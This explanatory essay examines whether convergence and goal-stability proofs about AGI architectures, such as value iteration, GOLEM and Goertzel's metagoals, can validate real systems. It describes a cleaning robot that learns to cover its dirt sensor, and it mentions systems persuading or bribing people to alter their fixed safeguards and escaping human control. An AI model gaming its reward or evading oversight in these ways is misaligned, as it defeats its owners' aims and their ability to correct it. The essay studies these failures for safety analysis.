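# Proving versus testing the properties of AGI architectures

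## What is being proved, and what is being tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could learn and carry out roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have proposed many designs for AGI, and some make mathematical claims about their designs, such as that learning will stabilize, that the system will withstand disturbances, or that it will keep its goals while it rewrites its own code. Other researchers put little weight on such theorems and would rather build the system and run it. Proofs and tests are often about different things, so this disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what a given proof or test is about.

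### Architecture, trained system, deployed system

An architecture is the fixed design of an AI system before it has learned anything: its components, the connections between them and its update rules. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) calls it a blueprint and compares it to a car assembly line. The line sets the order of work, so the axle must be in place before anyone can mount a wheel, but it doesn't specify whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts. The paper's definition is narrow and leaves even the learning algorithm to whoever implements the blueprint.

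A trained system results when somebody implements an architecture and lets it learn. One architecture can yield many trained systems, because the data and the random starting values differ. Some properties, such as whether the design contains a feedback loop, follow from the wiring alone, so every implementation shares them. For claims about how a particular agent behaves, de los Riscos and colleagues require "mathematical or empirical certification" of the agent itself. For example, to apply a textbook theorem that a certain kind of learning converges, somebody must first show that the agent meets each of the theorem's assumptions. De los Riscos and colleagues mark the formalism in this part of their working paper as deprecated but keep the ideas behind it, and this idea needs no category theory.

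A claim can also be about the trained system once it is deployed among users, operators and other machines. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers. The same car, unchanged, may be unsafe among other self-driving cars because they may behave differently from people. So a trained system can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another, and a theorem about its architecture may not be relevant to either case.

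### Two one-line update rules

Most of the mathematical claims concern dynamics, or how a system's internal state changes from step to step under its update rules and inputs. A large model's state may consist of billions of numbers, but a system with no inputs and a single number as its state is enough to show the ideas.

Take the rule x → 0.5x + 1, which halves the current value and adds one. Started at 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, and goes on approaching 2. At 2 itself nothing moves, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A state that the update rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Now take x → 1.5x − 1. Its fixed point is also 2, but from 10 it gives 14, 20, 29, 42.5, and even a start at 2.1 drifts away, to 2.15, 2.225, 2.3375 and onwards. Call these the halving rule and the runaway rule. Subtracting 2 from both sides shows what separates them:

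- halving rule: new x − 2 = 0.5 × (x − 2)
- runaway rule: new x − 2 = 1.5 × (x − 2)

One rule halves the distance from 2 at every step, and the other increases it by half. So a proof that a system has a fixed point does not show whether the system will ever reach it.

Convergence means that the state, or some measured quantity, approaches a limit as the steps go on. Stability means that a small disturbance stays small or dies out. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the exact definitions. A fixed point is stable if, for every tolerance ε, there is a margin δ such that every state starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby states also return to it in the limit. If a rule multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the same factor at each step, the point is asymptotically stable when the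 factor is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. When the factor is exactly 1, the point is stable but not asymptotically stable. For example, the rule x → 4 − x has its fixed point at 2, and a state that starts at 3 alternates between 3 and 1, so the disturbance neither grows nor dies out.

None of this makes 2 a good value to converge to. If the designer wanted 3, the halving rule converges to the wrong answer from every starting point.

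Designers rarely have an equation this simple, so they look for properties that imply convergence without computing the path. One such property is contraction, which means that each update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below one. The halving rule is a contraction. For example, it sends 10 and 4 to 6 and 3, reducing the gap from 6 to 3. In a complete space (roughly, one with no points missing), the Banach fixed-point theorem, which *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its standard form, guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeating the update leads to it from any start. The version in *Economic Networks* (2022) also bounds the speed of convergence. After n steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most the initial distance times the factor to the power n. With a factor of 0.5, ten steps cut the distance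 from 8 to less than 0.01.

The theorem matters for AI because of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Theorists describe the best achievable future reward from each situation as the fixed point of an update called the Bellman operator. If they can show that this operator is a contraction, they know that exactly one solution exists.

Bringing states closer together by a constant factor is a stricter condition than just bringing them closer together. The rule x → x + 1/x, for numbers from 1 upwards, brings any two different states closer together, but it has no fixed point because 1/x is never zero. Starting from 1, it gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and keeps growing without limit. The shrinking gets weaker as x grows, so no single factor below one covers every pair. Someone who checked only that states get closer together would wrongly conclude that the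 rule converges.

A Lyapunov function is another such tool. It is an energy-like quantity that, as Bof and colleagues define it, is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else nearby, and never larger after a step than before it. If a continuous function of this kind exists, the fixed point is stable, and if the function also strictly decreases at every step that starts away from the fixed point, the fixed point is asymptotically stable. For the halving rule, (x − 2)² works, since each step cuts it to a quarter of its value. Under the runaway rule, each step multiplies the same quantity by 2.25. Finding a Lyapunov function is the hard part. For linear rules, solving an equation gives one. For nonlinear rules, the same method may fail, and when it works, it does so only in some neighbourhood of the fixed point, so the guarantee may no longer hold once a disturbance pushes the state outside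 it.

### Conjecture, proof, machine-checked proof, test

Someone who has watched the halving rule produce 6, 4, 3, 2.5 may guess that it approaches 2 from every starting number. Without an argument, that guess is a conjecture, however plausible. Running the rule for a hundred steps from each of a thousand starting values gives a test result, which covers only those thousand runs on that computer. The two lines of algebra above are a proof on paper, which covers every starting number and any number of steps, provided the algebra contains no mistakes.

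A mistake is unlikely in a two-line proof but not in a forty-page one, and checking the proof by machine removes most of that risk. The author writes the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts it only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) formalizes Banach's theorem in the proof assistant Coq, including a version for subsets of the space. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem they intended, because Coq cannot check that.

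All of these proofs concern a rule about numbers, and a program may not follow that rule exactly. Suppose a programmer implements the halving rule with whole numbers and rounds down. From 10, the program gives 6, 4, 3, 2 and stays at 2, so a test that starts there misses the fault. From 0, it gives 1, then computes 1.5, rounds it down to 1, and stays at 1, so a test that starts there finds the fault in two steps. The proof is still sound, but the program follows a different rule, which has a second fixed point.

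The philosopher James Fetzer based a general objection on this gap. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal things running in physical machines. He thought proof could not establish complete reliability, even in theory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies on behalf of practitioners. People who verify a security architecture typically assume that the underlying encryption is unbreakable, and someone needs to attend to every such assumption, though not necessarily with another proof. Paulson's position is stronger in practice. One can redo the proof for whole-number arithmetic with rounding, and it will then fail exactly where the program goes wrong. This narrows the gap to the compiler and the chip, but Fetzer is right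 that no proof about a model can close it by itself.

### Dijkstra's remark, and its counterpart for proof

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, Alan Perlis proposed that the right set of test cases would exhaust the problem, so the task was to find them. Dijkstra answered that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence (Buxton and Randell, eds., *Software Engineering Techniques*, 1970). The usually quoted version is from his *Notes on Structured Programming*, which says that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

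In the *Notes*, Dijkstra derives the remark from a calculation. His university had bought a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of factors, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. The remark does not hold when the set of inputs is small enough to test completely, because trying every input is then a proof of correctness, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

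The slogan leaves out Dijkstra's condition that testing is hopeless as a demonstration of correctness as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, dated July 1970, recommends studying the internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Reasoning then covers the vast majority of cases, leaving only a few to test. This reply to Perlis partly concedes his point, because it offers a way to find the right test cases. It also depends on a structure that a person can follow. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write programs with that in mind, but nobody writes the learned parameters of a neural network line by line.

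A proof can cover every case, but only within the model that somebody wrote down, and only for the property that somebody specified. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with such a theorem can still go wrong because φ is false in the real world, or because φ holds and the agent satisfies ψ, but ψ was the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

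Engineers use "verification" for checking whether they are building the system right, and "validation" for checking whether they are building the right system. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the contrast to Barry Boehm in 1984, and *The difference between verification and validation* (Easterbrook, 2010) gives nearly the same wording, from a guide Easterbrook drafted for NASA. Verification compares a system with its specification, the formal statement of the property it is supposed to have, and validation compares it with what people want. The vacuum cleaner meets its specification but doesn't do what people want, so it passes verification and fails validation.

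Testing can be used for both verification and validation, but proof can be used only for verification. Running a program against its specification is verification by testing. Letting the vacuum cleaner loose in a real room and looking at the floor is validation by testing. Formal verification is proof that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification. Proof cannot establish that ψ is desirable, because "desirable" has no formal definition from which to derive this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that formal verification provides a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", but in 2025 it judged that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

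### Why the question arises for AGI

With most software, people live with these limits by fixing failures after they are reported. This works only if somebody can still make the repair. The *Singapore Consensus* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". If that can happen, a test that reveals the failure by causing it comes too late, and tests on weaker or confined systems are evidence about a different system. The same document reports that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control within several years ranges from implausible to likely. People who consider it implausible have less reason to seek a proof in advance, but even someone who doesn't think it likely may want better evidence than trial and error.

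The other reason is self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, learning rule or goals. A test result applies to the version that was tested. A proof about the original system applies to later versions only if it covers the process that produces them, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* warns that Gödel's incompleteness results block the obvious way of doing this. Even a small change can matter: in the toy rules, changing 0.5 to 1.5 and +1 to −1 turns the halving rule into the runaway rule. The fixed point is still at 2, but the proof of convergence no longer applies.

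## What has been conjectured and proved about proposed AGI architectures?

De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, whose comparative framework asks for certification of each agent, are also designing their own architecture. They have a convergence proof for one of its components and a list of things they would like to prove about the rest. Ben Goertzel, a researcher with the open-source AGI project OpenCog, has worked on similar questions since at least 2008. He has mostly produced conjectures and sketches that lay out the main steps of a proof but leave some of them undone.

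### A module that provably converges

*Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) proposes an architecture built from schemas, which are reusable pieces of knowledge such as a prediction of what an action will lead to. Cognitive modules run procedures on the schemas, and an agent's mind consists of many modules and a memory. The architecture is meant to be consistent, meaning that its operations never merge distinct schemas, and complete, meaning that the operations can express everything the modules need. Running the modules repeatedly is also meant to lead to stable representations or policies. The paper presents these statements as "guiding principles and proof objectives". They are weaker than conjectures in the usual sense because they are still too informal to prove or refute.

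The proof in the paper's first appendix is about a module that does value iteration, a standard planning method. The agent has finitely many possible observations and finitely many possible decisions. One table holds the probability T(o, d, o′) that decision d, taken at observation o, leads to observation o′, and another holds the reward R(o, d, o′) for that step. The module fills in a third table, V(o), with the best total reward that the agent can expect from o onwards. A reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ times its face value, and γ is called the discount. In each round, the module replaces every entry of the table:

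new V(o) = max over d of Σ T(o, d, o′) × (R(o, d, o′) + γV(o′)), where the sum runs over all o′

A decision's score is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of where the agent ends up, averaged over the possible outcomes. The new value of an observation is the highest score among the possible decisions.

To apply Banach's theorem, de los Riscos and colleagues first show that this update is the Bellman operator. They do this by showing that updating the table and then reading it as a function gives the same result as reading it as a function first and then applying the operator. For a plain table this is almost immediate, since the two formulas are the same. They rely for convergence on CertRL, a 2020 project in which Vajjha and colleagues formalized convergence proofs for value iteration in Coq.

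The operator is a contraction if γ is below one. Suppose two value tables differ by at most D in any entry. The update applies the same rewards and probabilities to both, so for any given decision the terms in brackets differ by at most γD, and so do their averages. The values of the best decisions under the two tables therefore also differ by at most γD. Each update thus reduces the largest difference between the tables to at most γ times what it was. If γ is below one, there is exactly one fixed point, and the module approaches it from any initial table.

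The premises are that the tables are finite, the rewards are bounded, the entries of T for each observation and decision form a probability distribution, and 0 ≤ γ < 1. T and R must also stay fixed while the module runs.

The module's rate of convergence depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.9, the bound on the error falls a hundredfold in 44 updates, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. At γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 459 updates. At γ = 1, the operator may no longer shrink the error, so the argument fails.

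However, the module stops once the values change by less than a tolerance δ, and the proof does not cover this stopping rule. The contraction property bounds the remaining error by δγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.09, nine times the tolerance, so values that change by less than 0.01 are not necessarily correct to within 0.01. For example, an agent with only one observation and a reward of 1 at every step has the update V → 1 + 0.9V and a correct value of 10. Starting from 0, the module stops after the 45th update, which changes the value by 0.0097 and leaves it 0.087 too low. At γ = 0.99, the error could be as large as 0.99.

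The fixed point is also correct only for the model defined by T and R. If T does not match the world, the module converges just as quickly to the wrong values.

### Many modules at once

According to the appendix, "all internal models of the agent converge", but the module changes only the value table. In a working agent, other modules would revise the predictions in T while this one runs, and each revision can move the fixed point. The value table will eventually converge if the revisions get smaller and stop, but the proof doesn't show that they stop.

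Proving that each module converges by itself is not enough. Let two modules have the states x and y, and let each use the other's output:

- x → 0.5x + y
- y → 0.5y + x

If y stays at 1, the rule for x is the halving rule from the previous section, and x approaches 2. Likewise, y approaches 2 if x stays at 1. But if both modules run together from x = y = 1, they give 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and grow without limit. They would settle if each used only 0.3 of the other's output, because a joint update would then reduce the largest difference to at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of what it was. So a convergence theorem about the whole mind needs some limit on how strongly the modules affect one another. De los Riscos and colleagues don't yet have such a theorem, and they list the stability, convergence and long-term evolution of mental states as further work.

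The proof also has little to do with schemas, since value iteration would converge under the same premises in any other architecture. De los Riscos and colleagues call the result exploratory and say it shows feasibility and compatibility with their framework. That seems to me an accurate description of a known theorem in a new notation.

Their other appendix is about a module that learns causal structure. The module represents causes as arrows in a graph, and adds, deletes or reverses arrows as long as this improves a score. They state that it ends with a graph in the same equivalence class as the true one, which roughly means that the two graphs imply the same statistical independences. They label their argument a proof, but it is a one-sentence sketch that appeals to a correspondence with a framework by Mahadevan and adopts that framework's assumptions about the score without listing them.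 A search like this could in principle get stuck at a wrong graph that no single change improves, and the appendix relies on Mahadevan's work to rule this out.

### CogPrime, PRIMUS and cognitive synergy

Interaction between modules matters even more in Goertzel's designs, which combine many different algorithms. The best known is CogPrime, which he later renamed PrimeAGI. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller put their propositions about it in "Propositions About Environments in Which CogPrime Components are Useful", an online appendix to their book on the design. They say that none of the appendices are critical to understanding the book's key ideas. Fully proving the kind of proposition the title describes would show that a component helps in a certain environment, but would leave open whether the combined system converges or keeps its goals.

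The design's main hypothesis about the combined system is cognitive synergy. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, explain it in terms of combinatorial explosion, where the number of options grows too fast for a process to search. In a synergetic system, when one process runs into such an explosion, others can generally solve the problem without running into one themselves. This requires the processes to get stuck on different problems, and someone would have to show that CogPrime's particular algorithms do. Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) formalizes the notion through a series of models, from a bare agent to PrimeAGI. This makes the hypothesis precise enough to prove or refute, but it doesn't show that the algorithms satisfy the definition.

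Goertzel and Monroe add that a highly synergetic set of ten processes may contain no highly synergetic set of five. If that is true of CogPrime, disappointing results from a half-built version are weak evidence of how the finished one would perform. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test early, so a proof would be especially useful.

Goertzel and Monroe also propose a "Mind-World Correspondence Principle", under which a system with limited resources can be generally intelligent in a complex environment only if its internal dynamics share many of the environment's high-level patterns. For example, they think human minds are hierarchical because our part of the universe is full of hierarchies. The example is plausible, but a theorem would need to specify which patterns count and how many of them the system must share. They write that a comprehensive, detailed model of general intelligence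 is "not yet at hand".

Goertzel's later design is PRIMUS, which he and his colleagues are implementing in a software framework called OpenCog Hyperon. *ActPC-Chem* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes a learning core for PRIMUS in which small rewrite rules transform data and one another, and prediction errors and rewards determine which rules survive. Goertzel calls the paper speculative and illustrates the idea with thought experiments about a virtual robot bug. He also says that many aspects of PRIMUS are "only partially specified", which limits what anyone can prove about it as a whole, because a convergence theorem needs a definite update rule.

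### GOLEM and steadfastness

Goertzel has also asked whether a system can keep its goals while it rewrites itself. His blog post *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008) describes "goal drift", in which a system's changes to its own code unintentionally change its goals. He wrote that he had some new ways to formalize the problem but no answer to it.

In the blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), Goertzel proposed a design and conjectured that it would be steadfast, meaning that it would keep pursuing the same goals over a long period. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents such a design, called the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It is a meta-architecture because it can wrap around different AI systems, including OpenCog.

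The 2010 version works as follows:

- An operating program controls what the system does, and a searcher looks for better programs.
- A predictor estimates how likely each possible future is if a given program takes over. A fixed tester checks predictors against a database of the system's past.
- A goal evaluator outside the system scores each possible future.
- A fixed metaprogram combines the predictions with the scores and installs the program with the highest expected score.

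The goal evaluator also counts preserving this whole arrangement as part of the goal. A program that would disable the evaluator therefore leads to lower-scoring futures, which is a reason for the metaprogram to reject it. Goertzel thought one could "very likely prove" that the system keeps its architecture, provided that the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware.

He said explicitly that this was a conjecture and that he had completed only part of a proof. The 2014 paper gives an "informal but careful argument", and his review *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) still calls it a sketch of a formal argument.

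A proof would need more than the two premises in the post. One missing premise is that the predictor will correctly predict when a program is dangerous, since otherwise the metaprogram won't reject it. The tester can only check predictions about the past, and a good record on those helps least when a program is unlike any the system has run before.

Another is about how much weight preservation gets. Suppose an intact architecture is worth 10 points, and a new program has a 10% chance of destroying it. The expected loss is 1 point, so the metaprogram will install the program if it is expected to add 2 points on the rest of the goal. After twenty such choices, with independent risks, the architecture has about a 12% chance of still being intact. Ruling this out requires assuming that preservation outweighs everything else or that no program can damage the fixed parts.

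Steadfastness is much easier to prove if the system really cannot change its fixed parts, but mainly because the premises already include most of it, since the goals stay the same when the component that defines them does. Goertzel accepts that this moves the difficulty to the evaluator, which has to keep giving good advice as the world changes. A second evaluator could supervise the first, but the chain of evaluators has to end somewhere, perhaps with a person. In reply to a comment, he also said that with heuristic search it was unclear how strong the assumptions would have to be to get interesting theorems without hideously complex proofs. He contrasted this with the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting design that he considered infeasible.

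*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) suggests a looser use of GOLEM, in which the top-level goals may change, but usually much more slowly than the rest of the system. Some theorists expect such systems to drift towards megalomania or wireheading (manipulating their own reward signal). The paper quotes Goertzel's reply that he sees no rational reason to believe this, and suspects that if such systems tend towards anything, it is more likely to be compassion. He calls this an intuition, so it is at most a conjecture.

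### Metagoals and contraction

By the end of 2024, Goertzel doubted that fixed parts would work at all in systems at or above the human level. He argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) that a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system could persuade or bribe people to change them. This objection also applies to GOLEM's fixed components. He instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change.

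In the simplest version, G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal tells the system to modify itself so that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

for some c below one. Every change in the goals must then be smaller than the previous one by at least this factor. With c = 0.9 and a first change of size 1, the later changes are below 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and all the changes together add up to less than 10. The goals settle down, though possibly some distance from where they began.

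Goertzel describes the system by a probability distribution over its possible states, which include its goals, because its behaviour is partly random. An operator F turns the distribution for one long interval into the distribution for the next. If F is a contraction on average, a probabilistic version of Banach's theorem implies that the system approaches a single equilibrium distribution wherever it starts. He argues that F should be a contraction because the metagoal keeps reducing differences between goals, and goals largely determine behaviour.

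This argument has a gap because the metagoal relates a system's goals only to its own earlier goals, whereas Banach's theorem requires any two starting states to move closer together. Two copies of a system could start with goals 100 units apart and both shift their goals by 1 unit, then 0.5, then 0.25, always in the same direction. They would satisfy the metagoal for any c above 0.5 but always stay 100 units apart, so F is not a contraction.

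Closing the gap would cause a different problem. A contraction leads to the same fixed point from every starting state, so a system with kind goals and a system with cruel goals would approach the same equilibrium, and neither would keep its initial goals. One could try to prove contraction only in a small region around the original goals, but one would then also have to show that the system never leaves this region, which is most of what goal stability means.

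An equilibrium distribution doesn't imply stable goals either. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin after every interval to decide whether to protect people or harm them. After one toss the distribution is fifty-fifty, whatever it was before, and it stays that way. This F brings any two distributions together in a single step, so it is as strong a contraction as possible, yet the system switches goals half the time. The argument can exclude this system because it violates the metagoal, but then the stability has to come from the system's obeying the metagoal, which the argument assumes.

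Goertzel expects the system's goals to keep changing slightly at random, and compares the system to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. The metagoal works like the damping, but unlike an oscillator's spring, it doesn't pull the goals back to where they started, so small random changes could add up over time.

He lists seven ways in which the contraction argument could fail. For instance, the metagoal may have too little influence, or later self-modifications may erode it. Noise or rare catastrophes may push goals apart faster than the metagoal brings them together, and the dynamics may be discontinuous or have several stable states. The distance measure may also miss important differences between goals. If it counted changed words, "protect people" and "never protect people" would be close together despite being opposites.

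In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the distance measure can also change. To analyse a changing measure, Goertzel introduces a second, fixed measure that covers goals, metagoals and measures together. He assumes that changes that shrink under the system's current measure also shrink under the fixed one, an assumption that would need its own proof.

### What Schauder's theorem adds

Goertzel considers the contraction metagoals somewhat blunt. For systems with very large computing resources, he proposes a metagoal that lets goals change by at most k per interval. This limits how fast the goals change but not how far they can move in total, so with k = 0.01 they could still move by 10 units in 1,000 intervals.

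The argument for this metagoal uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, under which every continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a normed vector space to itself has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem is the finite-dimensional version. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is compact, roughly, if it contains all its limit points and finitely many balls of any given size can cover it.

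Unlike Banach's theorem, Schauder's doesn't require the map to bring points closer together, so it doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point or that repeating the map leads to one. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), for numbers from 0 to 1, satisfies the premises of Schauder's theorem and has two fixed points, 0 and 0.75. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.36, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and never settles. Even when it starts at 0.76, it moves away from 0.75, first to 0.73 and then to 0.79.

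Goertzel is aware of this and uses constructive versions of the theorem, which include a search procedure. The procedure divides the set into small blocks, evaluates the map at selected points, and refines the promising blocks until it finds a point that the map moves by less than some ε. He suggests that a system searching for good self-modifications would do something similar and therefore approach an approximate fixed point.

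The analogy is weak because a search procedure can try any point, while a running system goes wherever its dynamics take it. Searching for a fixed point of the rule above easily finds 0.75, but the rule still won't lead there. Goertzel's system would have to use its search to change its own dynamics in the right way, and the sketch assumes that it will succeed.

The premises have the same problem. The metagoal requires the system to keep its likely states within a compact and convex set and to make its behaviour depend continuously on its past. Goertzel then uses these conditions to argue that the system will reach a stable regime. His argument therefore applies only to systems that already follow the metagoal well. Compactness is the most plausible of the conditions, since limits on hardware and energy restrict which states a system can reach.

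Even the existence of a fixed distribution is less informative than it sounds. If a machine and its environment together have finitely many states and constant probabilities of moving between them, a standard result about Markov chains guarantees that some distribution stays the same from step to step, whatever the machine's goals are and however often they change.

Goertzel also sketches an argument that these metagoals would lead a system to understand itself, because it can't search for good self-modifications if it has become too complex to predict. This shows that self-understanding would be useful for following them, but not that the system will acquire enough of it.

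He describes his proofs as "roughly sketched" and recommends more rigorous mathematics and experiments with existing systems. He wants to bias systems towards stable goals, but doesn't claim to guarantee them. One of the hybrid metagoals he suggests would let a system abandon both goal stability and moderated change if its survival or growth seemed infeasible under them. A proof that such a system keeps its goals would have to show that this situation never arises, which depends on the environment as well as the architecture.

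## What would a proof have to establish to validate an architecture?

The proof that value iteration converges is correct, but by itself it gives nobody a reason to trust an agent that uses value iteration. To get from a theorem about an architecture to the conclusion that a particular system will do what people want, someone has to show all of the following:

1. The theorem is valid.
2. Its premises hold in the trained system.
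3. The code matches the mathematical model.
4. The system gets close enough to the limit in usable time.
5. The property survives when other components join the system, when the system meets new inputs and when it modifies itself.
6. The property implies what people want.

Small doubts about each item add up. Suppose a designer is 90% confident of each of the six items, given that the earlier ones hold. The designer should then be only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, confident that the whole argument is correct. A machine-checked proof may raise confidence in the theorem to nearly 100%, but confidence in the whole argument would still be only about 59%. If the argument fails, the system may still work well for other reasons.

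### Attaching a theorem to an agent

The comparative framework by de los Riscos and colleagues is a way of organizing the first two items. The relevant part, which they have marked as due for revision, sorts properties into three kinds:

- Structural properties follow from the wiring of the architecture. For example, their reinforcement learning architecture has at most one loop through which experience changes stored knowledge, and anyone can confirm this from the diagram.
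- Informational properties concern how an architecture lets agents store and pass on knowledge. In the same architecture, everything that the agent retains goes into a single store of parameters.
- Semantic properties concern the behaviour of a particular agent, which depends on its algorithms and data as well as the wiring.

Convergence of an agent's learning is a semantic property, so someone has to certify it for each agent individually. A semantic certificate consists of a theorem, a mapping from the theorem's symbols to parts of the agent, and evidence that those parts satisfy the theorem's premises.

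For value iteration, the mapping identifies which array in the agent is the value table V, which array holds the probabilities T, and which number is the discount γ. The evidence could be a machine-checkable proof, a written argument or a set of direct checks, such as confirming that each row of T sums to 1 and that γ is below 1. If a checking program correctly accepts the evidence and the theorem is valid, the theorem's conclusion holds for the agent.

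The theorem comes from outside, and the certificate doesn't include its proof. De los Riscos and colleagues designed it this way so people can use existing theorems from probability or control theory without first translating them into category theory.

The mapping deserves as much attention as the evidence. An agent might have two discount settings, 0.9 for training in simulation and 1 for planning after deployment. If someone maps γ to the training setting, every check will succeed, but the certificate will cover a part of the agent that no longer matters. The evidence also concerns a mathematical model of the agent, so the certificate doesn't show whether the running code matches that model.

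De los Riscos and colleagues attach constraints to each architecture, and an agent counts as a realization of the architecture only if it satisfies them. This makes it easy to overestimate what has been proved. For reinforcement learning, one constraint is that the agent's updates lead towards a solution of the Bellman equation, so "every agent with this architecture converges" is true by definition. The hard part is showing that a given program satisfies the constraint.

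They also give conditions for combining the certificates of two components. The two mappings have to fit together, and the evidence for the parts has to cover every premise of the theorem about the whole, with extra checks on the interface if necessary. But somebody still has to supply that theorem. The two coupled modules from the previous section, for example, could each have had a valid certificate even though they diverge together.

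Each time an agent rewrites its own update rule, somebody has to check the proof's premises again. This is practical if a check takes much less time than the interval between rewrites. An agent that changes itself every minute but needs an hour-long check will spend nearly all its time either waiting for the check or running without a valid certificate.

### A cleaning robot that learns to cover its sensor

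A system can satisfy almost every item on the list and still do the wrong thing. In a simple example, a cleaning robot gets its reward from a sensor that measures dirt on the floor. At each step, it can clean, which earns 1, or keep the sensor covered, which earns 1.2 because a covered sensor detects no dirt. The robot has only one possible observation, and new dirt arrives as fast as the robot removes it, so the rewards never change.

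With γ = 0.9, cleaning at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Covering the sensor at every step is worth 1.2 times as much, or 12. The value-iteration update is

new V = max(1 + 0.9V, 1.2 + 0.9V) = 1.2 + 0.9V

Its only fixed point is 12, and the robot therefore learns to cover the sensor.

Researchers have already machine-checked the theorem from the previous section. Its premises hold for this robot because the table has one entry, the rewards are bounded and fixed, and γ is below 1, so a certificate for the robot would be valid.

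The code could still differ from the model. If a programmer stored the rewards as whole numbers, 1.2 would become 1 and the two decisions would tie, so the robot might keep cleaning because of this bug. Subtler mismatches are common in machine learning because programs use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that conclusions about a model become irrelevant if the proof treats these as real numbers. His warning is too strong for this robot, because covering scores 12 and cleaning scores 11.8 at the fixed point, and ordinary floating-point errors are far too small to close that gap. For a network with billions of parameters, someone would have to show that the errors stay small enough, which is much harder.

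Time isn't a problem here either. Starting from 0, the error after n updates is 12 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after 68 updates. But a more realistic robot would track which parts of the floor are dirty. With 20 patches of floor, each clean or dirty, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 patches about 10³⁰. The theorem would still hold, and the number of updates needed for a given accuracy would still depend only on γ and the initial error, but the robot would never finish the first update because it would have to fill in about 10³⁰ entries.

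Changing the system can also break the convergence. Suppose an engineer adds a motivation module that adds a bonus of 0.2V to the reward at every step. The update becomes 1.2 + 1.1V, and the value grows without limit. The value also grows without limit if the robot sets its own γ to 1, because each update then adds 1.2. If the robot moves to a new house and keeps learning, it converges to the right values for the new rewards. If its learning is switched off, it keeps acting on values from the old house.

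Even if none of this happens, the robot fails on the last item, because its owner wants a clean floor. Convergence makes this failure more dependable, since the robot ends up covering its sensor whatever values it starts with. If covering earned only 0.8, the values would be 10 for cleaning and 8 for covering, and the robot would learn to clean. The proof of convergence would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish the good robot from the bad one.

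Even an apparent improvement to the robot can change whether it cleans or covers its sensor. Suppose the robot must first spend two steps without reward fetching a cloth, after which the sensor stays covered. At γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72 and cleaning is worth 10, so the robot cleans. At γ = 0.95, the plan is worth about 21.7 and cleaning is worth 20, so the robot fetches the cloth. Learning converges at both settings, so an engineer who raised γ to make the robot plan further ahead would keep the guarantee of convergence, but the robot would stop cleaning the floor.

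### Guaranteed safe AI

To rule out the covered sensor, a proof has to be about the floor. That requires a mathematical description of the floor, the dirt and what the robot does to them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI systems provide such descriptions together with quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three components:

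- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

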